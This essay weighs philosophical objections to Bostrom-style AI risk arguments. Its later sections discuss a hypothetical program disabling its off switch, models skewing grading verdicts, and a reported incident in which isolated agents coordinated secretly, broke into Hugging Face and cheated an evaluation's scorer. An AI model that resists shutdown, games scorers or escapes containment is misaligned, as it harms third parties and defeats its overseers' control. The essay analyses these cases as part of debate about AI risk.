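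One of Floridi's reasons is that growth that looks exponential can follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. In the newsletter, he borrows a joke from The Economist, which noted that the average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, and calculated that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) says that predictions like Kurzweil's extend Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors in computers doubles every two years. But there is a physical limit to how many transistors fit on a chip.

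Suppose a program scores 1 on some test of ability, its score at first doubles every year, and the best human score is 500. If growth flattens towards a ceiling *L*, the score after *t* years is *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2^(−*t*)).

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 91 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 | 100 |

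After three years the columns are almost the same, so we can infer little about later growth from early growth. Floridi makes this point, and it is a good objection to anybody who simply extends a line. But two of these programs level off, one of them far above the human score. We know roughly how large a turkey can grow, because its legs have to carry it. Floridi gives no comparable reason to think that machines will level off below human ability.

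Floridi also points out that Moore's law describes computing power, not intelligence. His example is his robot vacuum cleaner, which may clean better every year but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card. He is right that more transistors would not change that, but the vacuum cleaner is as poor a sample of what computers could do as Searle's spell-checker, because somebody might write a different program for the same chips.

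Floridi's most serious reason is that we have no idea how to begin engineering true AI, "not least because" we understand so little about how our own brains and intelligence work. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his favourite example, the dishwasher, which cleans plates by a method quite unlike ours. Its inventors did not need a theory of how we coordinate our hands and eyes at a sink. Ignorance about the brain would be a serious obstacle only if a superintelligence had to work the way a brain does.

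The first half, that nobody knows where to start, was reasonable in 2015, but its force depends on how quickly such ignorance can end. Floridi recalls a colleague who argued that people once thought flight impossible too, and he answers that by this logic we should also expect to become immortal. In comparing Floridi and Bostrom, *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) quotes a better example from Stuart Russell. The physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy, and less than twenty-four hours later Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction. One lucky case does not make superintelligence likely, and alchemists never learned to make gold. But Floridi's argument needs a claim about the whole future, and our not knowing how to begin today doesn't establish one.

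One argument in the Aeon essay might have supplied it. The essay appeals to undecidable problems, for which no algorithm can always give a correct yes-or-no answer, in a passage that Futurist Gerd's *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi* reproduces. The standard example is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. These limits are real, but nobody has shown that people can solve such problems either. A machine that could not solve them might still outdo us at everything we can do.

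### Prepared environments

Floridi insists that machines outperform people in more and more tasks with no understanding at all. If so, lack of understanding cannot by itself limit what they do. Yet he treats it as a limit when he says that today's technologies have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and that however many zeros you add, you stay where you started. Their intelligence may be zero as he uses the word, but their results are not, because by his own account a phone now plays chess better than a master. Results do add up, and Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance.

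Floridi anticipates this reply. He writes that if doing more and more things better than us counts as thinking, "then we are having a linguistic debate". He is right, and Bostrom can accept his use of the word "thinking". The remaining question is how many things machines will be able to do without thinking.

His best answer is "enveloping", his term for fitting the world to the machine. Carmakers, for example, build factories in which each part arrives at the same place and angle, so that a robot can handle it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on a later book of Floridi's, uses the dishwasher to explain the idea, since it depends on an enclosed space that suits the machinery. Floridi says that while philosophers were debating true AI, everybody else was filling the world with sensors, applications and data, until much of it suited computers.

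This explains why a machine's success can be misleading. A dishwasher gets plates as clean as any person could, but you cannot infer that next year's model will clear the table, because the result depends partly on the people who designed the racks and loaded the plates. Similarly, a program that lands aircraft relies on runways, beacons and maps that people made and maintain. Inferring from a list of such successes that a machine could do everything ignores the preparation behind each one.

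Floridi could press this argument further against Bostrom than he does. If a machine turned on humanity, people would try to disrupt its surroundings by cutting cables, covering cameras and feeding it false data. A chess opponent is hostile too, but plays within the rules. If machines succeed because their conditions are orderly, they should do worst in the kind of conflict Bostrom fears.

However, people keep enlarging the envelope, and it already contains much of what they depend on. The land planner from Russell's argument could receive satellite photographs and send out building contracts from within a computer-friendly environment, without being able to move around or understand what a farm is. Keeping machines inside prepared environments makes them safe only to the extent that people keep important things outside, and Floridi says people are moving those things inside.

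The people in Bostrom's scenario also don't know until late that they are in a conflict. They keep using the machines because the machines have always worked. If they noticed in time, they could still dismantle the envelope, for example by insisting on paper contracts. Whether they could do so quickly enough depends on how much they had come to rely on it.

Enveloping is therefore a good reason to doubt that skill in one prepared setting will carry over to unprepared ones. But Floridi's claim that superintelligence will never happen also requires prepared settings to stay narrow, and enveloping gives no reason to think they will.

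### Agency without intelligence

Language models challenge this view, since people wrote most of the world's text for one another, not for machines. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) concedes that the models' abilities are extraordinary and that readers often cannot tell their writing from a person's. He still holds that they do not think, reason or understand, and that they are not a step towards the AI of science fiction. In his view, they work statistically on the form of texts to do what we do by grasping their meaning.

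Floridi concludes that we have "liberated agency from intelligence". He contrasts a language model with a sea wave, which changes the beach but cannot learn to do so better. The model can improve because its developers adjust it according to how well its answers do. He therefore considers it a new kind of agent, one that acts successfully and improves without being intelligent. The title of a further paper, from February 2025, refers to a "multiple realisability of agency thesis", the idea that quite different kinds of thing can be agents.

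This is close to what Bostrom's argument assumes. A system that acts successfully and improves its behaviour has at least modest functional goals, whether or not it means anything by what it does. Moritz College of Law's announcement of a talk by Floridi, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and "carry significant consequences" without understanding or intention. Searle would not call a machine dangerous by itself unless it had real intentions. Floridi drops that requirement, so he disagrees with Bostrom only about how capable such agents can become.

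In 2023, Floridi cited the brittleness of language models as evidence of AI's limits. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and got an idiotic answer instead of "Laura". He adds that such errors tend to disappear as developers correct them. In the same paper he suggests that language models could connect specialised systems into a "confederated AI", for instance by passing mathematical questions to a program built for mathematics. This would be an obvious way round the limits of enveloping. A dishwasher cannot clear the table, but a system that can call on a dishwasher, a table-clearing robot and a shopping service can do far more of the housework than any one of them.

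In 2025 Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis published a conversation in which Floridi says that Searle is "absolutely right" about computers and that his criticism still stands. He illustrates this with a million-piece jigsaw puzzle. You watch through a transparent screen as Raphael's *School of Athens* takes shape, and you assume that whoever is assembling it knows that the blue pieces are sky. But the machine on the other side detects only white pieces, and it tries their shapes against one another until they fit.

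The puzzle illustrates how a machine can do a job without understanding it, but it doesn't show a limit on what such machines can do, since the machine finishes the puzzle. Floridi says that our age will be remembered for discovering how much symbol processing can do where "we thought only semantics could produce what we want". If people were so wrong about which tasks require understanding, they should be less confident than Floridi is about the tasks that remain.

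His recent papers take the same position. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, consider abductive reasoning, in which someone infers the best explanation from the evidence, as a doctor does from a patient's symptoms. They argue that language models only appear to reason this way, because people's reasoning is already in the texts the models learned from. They advise users to check the output, since the model has not checked it against the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related claim in its full title, that the models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols come to be about anything.

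Even if both papers are right, a hospital would still want to know how often the model's diagnosis is correct, which might be very often or hardly ever. Unchecked output is a reason to expect certain kinds of error, but it does not show how common they are or whether another program could catch them.

### A plate of aubergine

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. To test this prediction, Floridi promised in the newsletter to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018.

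In the Financial Times, Floridi reported that there had been no progress and that programs still relied on tricks from the 1960s. One of them won that year's consolation prize. When a judge told it that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small, it replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know".

A polemical reply, The Next Web's *Just because robots can’t enslave us today* (2016), says that Floridi took this answer from the 2014 contest, not the 2015 one as he wrote, and that the same program scored 107 out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. The reply mostly appeals to the eminence of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, which proves nothing, but it fairly complains that one silly answer is weak evidence about the future of a technology.

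Floridi won the bet. In 2022 he wrote that it had been a safe one and that there was still no sign of a real winner. He called the test "a really, very low bar" and said that no AI had ever got over it. He considers passing necessary but not sufficient for a form of intelligence, and he compared the test to a driving test. If Alice fails, she is not a safe driver, but she may pass and still be unsafe.

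Three years later, a program passed the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then choose which was human. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot whose tricks Floridi thought programs were still using, 23 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 exceeded the pass mark Floridi had set in the Financial Times, which was that judges be unable to tell the difference 70 per cent of the time.

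Floridi has some good replies. A five-minute test is short, and he had complained years earlier about judges who waste their questions on whether the other party likes ice cream. He could also repeat that passing was never sufficient. In the 2025 conversation he goes further and says that we can learn "nothing" about a process from the quality of its output, just as a visitor cannot tell from clean plates who washed them.

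"Nothing" is too strong if passing is necessary for intelligence. Suppose you give a program 1 chance in 1,000 of being intelligent in Floridi's sense, and 1 chance in 10 of passing. An intelligent program would be sure to pass, so if this one passes, the probability that it is intelligent rises to 0.001 / 0.1, or 1 in 100. That is still low, and Floridi can lower it again by explaining how training on human texts produces the result. The tests therefore remove the evidence he gave in 2016 that nothing was changing, but they do not refute his view of what language models are.

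### Misuse and distraction

Floridi thinks the danger is humanity, not superintelligence. His newsletter essay blames H.A.L., or "Humanity At Large", a play on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Next Web objected that he never said what the actual challenges were. The Aeon essay, published a few months later, lists some, including lost jobs, manipulation by marketing and threats to human dignity.

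Floridi draws too neat a contrast between machines and people. His example of AI's stupidity is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and had to remove 16 hours later because it had absorbed abuse from users and was denying the Holocaust. Floridi says it worked no better than kitchen paper. The users behaved badly, but Microsoft did not want Tay's posts, and they came from a system that changed as it ran. Bostrom worries about the same gap between what people want and what their system does, but in a machine that nobody can simply take offline.

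Floridi also calls the fear of superintelligence irresponsible because it distracts rich societies from real evils. In 2022 he cited UNICEF and World Health Organization figures, according to which 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation.

Simeone gives this complaint its most sympathetic reading. She borrows the idea of "slow violence" from the environmental writer Rob Nixon, who uses it for harm that spreads gradually and out of sight. Bostrom's machine, which might strike without warning, makes a far better story than a search engine whose suggested queries repeat people's prejudices, but she reads Floridi as wanting attention for harms like the search engine's. She also notes that Floridi and Bostrom both dislike Terminator pictures and think the gradual progress of digital technology deserves watching.

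She is less convincing when she says that for Bostrom "logical possibility is enough". In the passage she quotes just before, he defends probabilistic predictions, which would be pointless if logical possibility were enough. He and Floridi disagree about how probable superintelligence is, and much of the difference in their priorities follows from that. Any time spent on superintelligence is wasted if it is as unlikely as the Four Horsemen, but it is hard to call the subject a distraction if the chance is one in ten.

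Simeone also reports an argument from Bostrom that partly answers the charge. Bostrom favours working on problems where one extra unit of effort makes a large difference. He says world peace would be wonderful, but so many people already work on it that a few more would hardly matter. The same reasoning might justify sending a few philosophers to work on a neglected risk even if clean water is more important, but it doesn't justify sending everybody.

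Dennett thought Searle was wrong about minds, but he saw much the same danger as Floridi. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that such machines are "helpless by themselves" but may help some people control the rest. Dennett calls them tools, not colleagues, and thinks the chief danger of present AI is that people will mistake it for the real thing. He had learned from the Loebner contests that even very intelligent people fall for simple tricks if they don't know how programs work.

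As remedies, he wants to license the operators of powerful systems, as we license pharmacists, and to hold companies liable for humanlike touches that encourage people to trust a machine too much. To get a licence, operators would have to pass an inverted Turing test, which tests the judge instead of the machine, by finding the gaps and weaknesses in the system.

Dennett also explains why Floridi's envelope may be hard to remove. People accept a small drawback for a useful new power, then come to depend on it until they can't manage without it, so that "options become obligatory". He compares this with the ancestors of today's primates, which ate so much fruit that they lost the ability to make vitamin C.

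He disagrees with Floridi about general artificial intelligence, which he calls strong AI. He thinks it is possible in principle but undesirable, partly because an artificial agent could not make a credible promise. Prison would barely trouble it, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software, so it would have little to lose by breaking its word. He says that today's machines are not agents, because nobody can persuade them with reasons, and that it is important to keep it that way, "which will take some doing". That remark conflicts with Floridi's view, because preventing something that will never happen takes no effort.

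## The claim that a machine without feelings wants nothing

Searle denied that machines have motives because he thought a program could not give them minds. Other critics argue from biology that only creatures with something to gain or lose care about what happens. They conclude that a machine, having nothing at stake, would have no reason to protect itself or compete with people, however capable it became.

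### Thinking and wanting

Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, argues that living things evolved to want food, sex and whatever else keeps life going. In his account, an animal has a self that makes choices because this helps it get what it wants, and thinking helps it choose better. A computer, he says, thinks but doesn't want anything, not even to survive, and so "real computers lack the capacity for malice".

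Baumeister allows one exception, a machine that rebels, but he thinks this would require something like free will. The computer would have to reprogram itself in ways nobody had specified in advance, and he sees nothing in a machine that could play the role that wanting plays in people. He adds that if computers did have an urge to go on existing, they would probably turn against the computer industry, because newer computers make old ones obsolete.

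This may well be how wanting arose in animals, but that doesn't mean that goals can't arise in other ways. Eyes evolved, but cameras can form images without having evolved. Baumeister could answer that a camera doesn't really see, but it still records the faces of people who walk past.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a related point on Edge, in a passage that MIRI quotes. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but that the goal comes from elsewhere: "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argued that despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, a version of the argument from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. The AI researcher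 Joscha Bach also denied that intelligence brings motives with it, in an essay excerpted in Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015). Bach expected artificial minds, at least at first, to have the motives of the organisations and people who use them.

Bostrom shares Pinker's premise, which amounts to the orthogonality thesis. Bensinger therefore accepts the premise but replies that it covers only final goals. Two machines with unrelated final goals may still need the same land and electricity. He adds that nature is "red in tooth and claw" because it is inhuman, not because it is male, as Pinker's remarks about alpha males might suggest.

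ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes another of Pinker's arguments. He says that a machine that turned people into paperclips because it was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence, because the machine would be stupid only by the standard of what people want. It also need not be oblivious, since it could predict that people would object. Pinker argues more plausibly that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge of anything. That is a prediction about engineers and their employers, and its truth doesn't depend on what machines feel.

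### Not giving a damn

Crane (2020) stated the objection in the title of his Times Literary Supplement article, *Computers don't give a damn*. The article is sometimes cited against the superintelligence books, but it reviews a different one, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. The article's subtitle concerns "the improbability of genuine thinking machines" rather than their dangers.

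The phrase comes from another philosopher, John Haugeland. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that Smith separates judgment from "reckoning", and that he thinks present programs only reckon. A program that has learned to recognise cats from millions of photographs is still only reckoning, because it has no "skin in the game". If it labels a cat as a dog, the mistake doesn't matter to it.

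Crane is careful about predicting what such programs will be unable to do. In the opening paragraph of *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (RealClearBooks, 2020), he recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which soon proved false. That same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Crane says Simon was wrong, but perhaps only about the timing.

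Deep Blue beat Kasparov without caring whether it won, so indifference does not prevent a machine from winning, at least at chess. Baumeister infers that because a computer cares about nothing, it will not hurt us. But patients would not be reassured to hear that their surgeon didn't care whether they lived, even if the surgeon bore them no malice. A machine that cares about nothing likewise has no concern for people to hold it back, so if it does harm them, it will not stop for their sake.

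### A chess engine's kind of wanting

The objection returned in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built by anything like current methods would kill everyone. Part of their argument is that training an AI to succeed at many kinds of task also trains it to want things.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's review of the book in Computational Complexity, replies that a computer is a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions and has no desires. The review grants that simple instructions can lead to behaviour nobody understands. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like. But the review says that our failure to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires, and that a program's seemingly goal-directed behaviour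 is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

That is a fair warning against reading desires into whatever puzzles us, but it gives no reassurance about behaviour. A guard dog's habit of biting strangers may also be a property of its training, but the dog is still dangerous. Rice's theorem implies that we can't in general tell from a program's code what it will do, so knowing that it only follows instructions tells us little about whether it is safe. The reviewer worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much. But someone who gives a machine a badly stated objective and leaves it unsupervised has trusted it too much, so this worry covers part of Bostrom's case.

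Changing Lanes' *Book Review* looks more closely at the chapter on wanting, where Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a robotaxi that has to get from city hall to the airport. A taxi trained on a fixed list of turns will work in Toronto but not in Los Angeles. To work in any city, it needs a model of the city it is in and the ability to plan a route. The reviewer takes the book to claim that such a taxi must want to arrive, but objects that it finds a way round a closed road, just as a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces those outputs from those inputs.

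Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, because by "wanting" they mean only a functional goal, or what Häggström calls a z-desire. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes them as saying that when a chess engine defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win".

However, Changing Lanes also asks why a general problem-solver should acquire *persistent* goals that it would protect against anyone who tried to change them. The chess comparison doesn't answer this, because a chess engine doesn't try to stop its owner from changing its settings or closing the program. The reviewer concludes that a system without genuine wants "wouldn't care about being shut down" and wouldn't plan around human interference. Such a system wouldn't care, but whether it would plan around interference depends on what its calculations take into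 account.

When Changing Lanes republished the review in 2026, it added a note about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive verdicts about 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers presented the same transcripts afresh and said that a *positive* verdict would bring the punishment, the models gave positive verdicts 3 per cent of the time. In both cases the models mostly chose the verdict that spared the author, which is how a functional goal shows itself. The reviewer now thinks that these models act on the consequences they anticipate, and calls this "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one". The gesture is modest, since each verdict was a short task that did not require a model to protect itself.

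### Goals with nothing at stake

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a version of the objection that does not mention feelings. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" tied to self-preservation, from the "myopic, narrow, circumscribed" targets that people program into machines. He thinks people who predict an AI takeover treat programmed targets as if they were evolved drives.

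Boudry's example is a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators. The moth neither intends nor understands this, but Boudry still calls it deception because genes for better patterns leave more copies and so have something at stake. A language model in use has nothing comparable at stake, since whether it deceives anyone makes no difference to its future. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Boudry says a language model would sit idle forever if no one gave it a request.

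Boudry is right that machines did not evolve under the pressures that made animals cling to life, which is a good reason not to expect greed or ambition in them. But if an entomologist paints the same pattern on a plain moth, birds will shy away from it just as they do from the evolved pattern, even though no gene's future depends on the paint. Boudry half concedes the point when he writes that the mere appearance of deception "can be worrying enough", and that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone. The model that waits forever is one that receives no requests, but companies build these systems to be used.

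### When staying switched on is useful

The main reply to all these critics is that a system set to reach a goal has a reason to keep running and to gather resources, whether or not it cares about either. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Boudry rejects it outright in another essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t: Against instrumental convergence*, while Russell claims it holds for *any* sufficiently capable system. A small calculation suggests that both are wrong.

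Suppose a program delivers *r* = 100 parcels a day. There is a probability *p* = 0.1 that its owners will switch it off tonight for good. It could disable the switch, but this would take half a day's work and so cost *c* = 50 parcels. If its objective counts parcels for *d* further days after today, the expected gain from disabling the switch is

*p* × *r* × *d* − *c*

| The objective counts parcels delivered | Further days (*d*) | Expected loss if it leaves the switch alone | Gain from disabling the switch |
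|---|---|---|---|
| today | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| this week | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| this year | 364 | 3,640 | 3,590 |

The three programs can be equally good at planning routes, and none of them minds being switched off. The one that counts only today's parcels leaves the switch alone because tampering with it would waste time, but the one that counts a year's parcels has a strong reason to disable it. The same difference applies to acquiring resources. A van that costs the equivalent of 200 parcels and adds 20 a day pays for itself in ten days, so only the yearly program has a reason to buy it.

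The reply therefore holds for systems that pursue outcomes over long periods, can predict what people will do, and have some way of interfering, but it fails for some other very capable systems. For example, a program that translated better than any human would gain nothing by staying switched on if its objective covered only the sentence it was translating.

The calculation also makes Baumeister's remark that computers would resent the computer industry look odd. If the owners plan to replace the parcel program with a faster one that has the same objective, the old program has a reason to help them install it, because more parcels will arrive. It has a reason to resist only if the replacement would deliver fewer parcels or do something else. Unlike an animal, which clings to its own life, the program would protect its objective and treat its survival as one means among others.

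An agent can have a reason to do something without doing it. Nearly every traveller could use more money, for example, but few would steal to get it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes up the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's distinction between two claims. The first is that power would be useful for a relevant range of possible goals. The second adds that superintelligent agents will pursue whatever is useful in this way. The paper argues that the strength of both claims depends on which goals such agents are likely to have and on how rational they are.

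The danger also depends on what people let machines do. The roboticist Joshua Bongard, whom Bensinger also excerpts, wrote in 2015 that the danger from thinking machines will match "how much leeway we give them". He expected that a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt would be useful and dull, while one told to "survive, reproduce, and improve the best way possible" would leave us very little time to study it. As Kraus notes, companies are already trying to build agents that act more autonomously, because such systems might be useful and profitable.

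### Knight Capital

In 2012, defective trading algorithms at the American firm Knight Capital made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes, losing the firm $440 million before tax. MIRI uses the case to show that harm on this scale does not require malice. The algorithms were efficient, but the programmers' instructions did not match their intentions.

The case counts directly against Baumeister's claim that a machine would need something like free will to act against its programmer's wishes, because an ordinary bug was enough to make this one do so. It is also hard to reconcile with Pinker's confidence that sophisticated societies will not empower artificially stupid systems, since a professional firm had given this one control of its money.

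But the case is poor evidence for instrumental convergence. The harm came from a fault, and nothing suggests that the algorithms predicted how the firm would respond to the losses or took any step to continue trading. Baumeister could reasonably say that this was a malfunction, whereas he was writing about machines that turn on people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case closer to the kind in dispute occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, on an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,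 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's main figures. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The motive that METR reconstructed was to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours, and spent the following days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

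Searle wrote that computers have "no autonomy, and no agency", meaning that no psychological reality lies behind what they do. Nothing in these reports contradicts that. The break-in does refute a different claim, that a computer does only what people direct it to do. OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack an outside company, and had tried to keep them apart. They still worked towards one outcome for days, through steps that nobody had laid down for them, and this put Hugging Face in the same danger whether or not Searle was right.

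The incident also partly supports Boudry's picture of machine goals. The agents' aim, as METR reports it, was narrow. They sought a score, not power or survival. A reader's comment on Boudry's essay described them as engaged in "functional self-preservation and replication", which goes well beyond that aim. A comment on the review in Changing Lanes, that the agents wanted to pass a test, is more accurate.

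The agents had a narrow target, the scorer, but pursuing it led them to break in at another company, much as a goal that concerns only parcels can lead a machine to interfere with its off switch. Boudry takes comfort from Drexler's observation that current systems are often loose collections of models with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. The roughly 1,200 agents were also a loose collection, yet they carried out a joint project that lasted several days.

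Much of the responsibility lies with people, as Bach and Baumeister would expect. OpenAI chose the evaluation, ran the agents in large numbers and relied on isolation that failed. Testers of hacking ability also commonly relax a model's safeguards, because a model that refuses every request cannot show them what it can do. An agent that breaks into a computer during such a test is doing the kind of thing its testers asked for, but in a place where they did not want it. Limiting what the agents could reach was evidently harder at OpenAI than the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested in 2015. In another of the essays that Bensinger excerpts, he wrote that it is easy to limit the resources a new system may use, and that engineers do this every day when they test new devices.

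When METR's investigators report a motive, they mean the aim that best explains what the agents did and wrote. They make no claim that any agent felt curious about the scorer or pleased to have fooled it, and the evidence doesn't establish whether the machines had an inner life. The text is an imperfect record even of the agents' conduct, since according to noze 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

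It is also unclear where the aim came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it and whether it emerged suddenly. If training had rewarded the agents for high scores however they got them, Baumeister could say that their aim came from people after all, though it would have come from what people rewarded rather than from anything those people wished for.

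## The claim that a machine without understanding cannot become capable enough

Baumeister grants that computers think, and argues only that they don't want anything. Other critics defend the ability claim, that without a mind a machine will never become capable enough to be dangerous. If they are right, Bostrom's case fails at its start, and nobody needs to settle what counts as a motive. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

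1. Anything capable enough to threaten humanity must have a mind.
2. No computer has a mind.
3. So no computer will become capable enough to threaten humanity.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists "AI Can't be Conscious" and "Superintelligence is Impossible" as separate objections, and premise 1 would connect them. The argument is valid, and people can test its conclusion by measuring what computers do. If a machine did well enough, at least one of the two premises would be false, but someone could still say either that the machine has a mind or that the task never needed one.

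### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks gave an engineer's version of the argument in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). His former company made the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that he thought might have more volition than any other robot. A Roomba can navigate around rearranged furniture, and when it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system, it circles until the noise dies down. But it treats a person as just another obstacle, and it doesn't know that houses exist. Brooks saw a similar gap in deep learning, which could recognize pictures of cats without grasping that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

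Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. Engineers had only recently made a winged aircraft land on a branch, more than a century after the first ones flew. They did it mainly by working out the equations of stalling flight. A malevolent AI would need much harder innovations. It would have to understand the world directly, have hands or tools that could outmanoeuvre people, and understand humans well enough to outwit them. Brooks thought this would most likely take centuries.

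He also cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI and concluded from it that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied in a comment that MIRI quotes. If nobody knows when such machines will arrive, he said, nobody should be confident that they are far away.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argues that people overrate machines because they see a performance and assume the competence that would come with it in a human being. In his example, a program correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gave that answer could also point to the baby and show you where to hold its bottle. The program can do neither, and it might label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby.

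This is a good warning, but it doesn't support premise 1. Suppose engineers improve the program until it locates the baby, rejects the collage and guides a robot's arm to the bottle. If competence is the ability to do all these related things, the program now has it. Bostrom's machine doesn't need any further kind of competence that makes no difference to the results. Brooks seems to mean the ability, since he describes researchers' attempts to supply some of what was missing and says that nobody knew how long it would take. His objection is therefore mostly about difficulty and time.

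### Bishop's humanity gap

Bishop argues in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. He bases the claim about understanding on the Chinese room argument, and the claim about consciousness on his own argument, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies".

Bishop argues that computation does not produce experience. A computer that runs a program on a fixed input goes through a definite series of states. A cup of tea also goes through a series of physical states, so you can pair the cup's first state with the program's first, its second with the program's second, and so on. On that pairing, the cup has carried out the same computation. If the computation were enough to produce an experience, the cup would have the experience too, and so would everything else in the universe, which Bishop finds unbelievable.

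One reply is that the pairing covers only the states the computer actually went through. Given a different input, the computer would have gone through different states, as its program specifies, and nothing similar is true of the tea. Even if Bishop can answer this, his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. A cup of tea cannot play chess, so if it shares a computation with a chess program in Bishop's sense, we can infer very little about what a thing can do from the computations it shares.

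The argument about insight does concern what a machine can do. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, while a machine working within the system cannot prove it. But the mathematician can see this only if she knows the system is consistent. A machine can often prove that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and for a program as complicated as a modern AI, the mathematician may not be able to do better.

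Bishop infers that there will always be a "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI will be more powerful than the AI alone. So he does not expect machines to make people redundant, but he still thinks they could threaten humanity's existence. He is especially worried about weapons that fire without a human decision. He quotes a Human Rights Watch report in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people.

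In this argument, the machine is dangerous because it doesn't understand. Bishop adds that such systems can escalate when they interact. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. This can happen if one program always charges 30 per cent more than the other, and the other always charges 1 per cent less than the first. Each round then multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99 = 1.287, so a $50 book passes $23 million in about 52 rounds, without either program needing to understand what a book is. Bishop fears that two robot armies on the Korean border could similarly turn a minor incursion into a nuclear confrontation.

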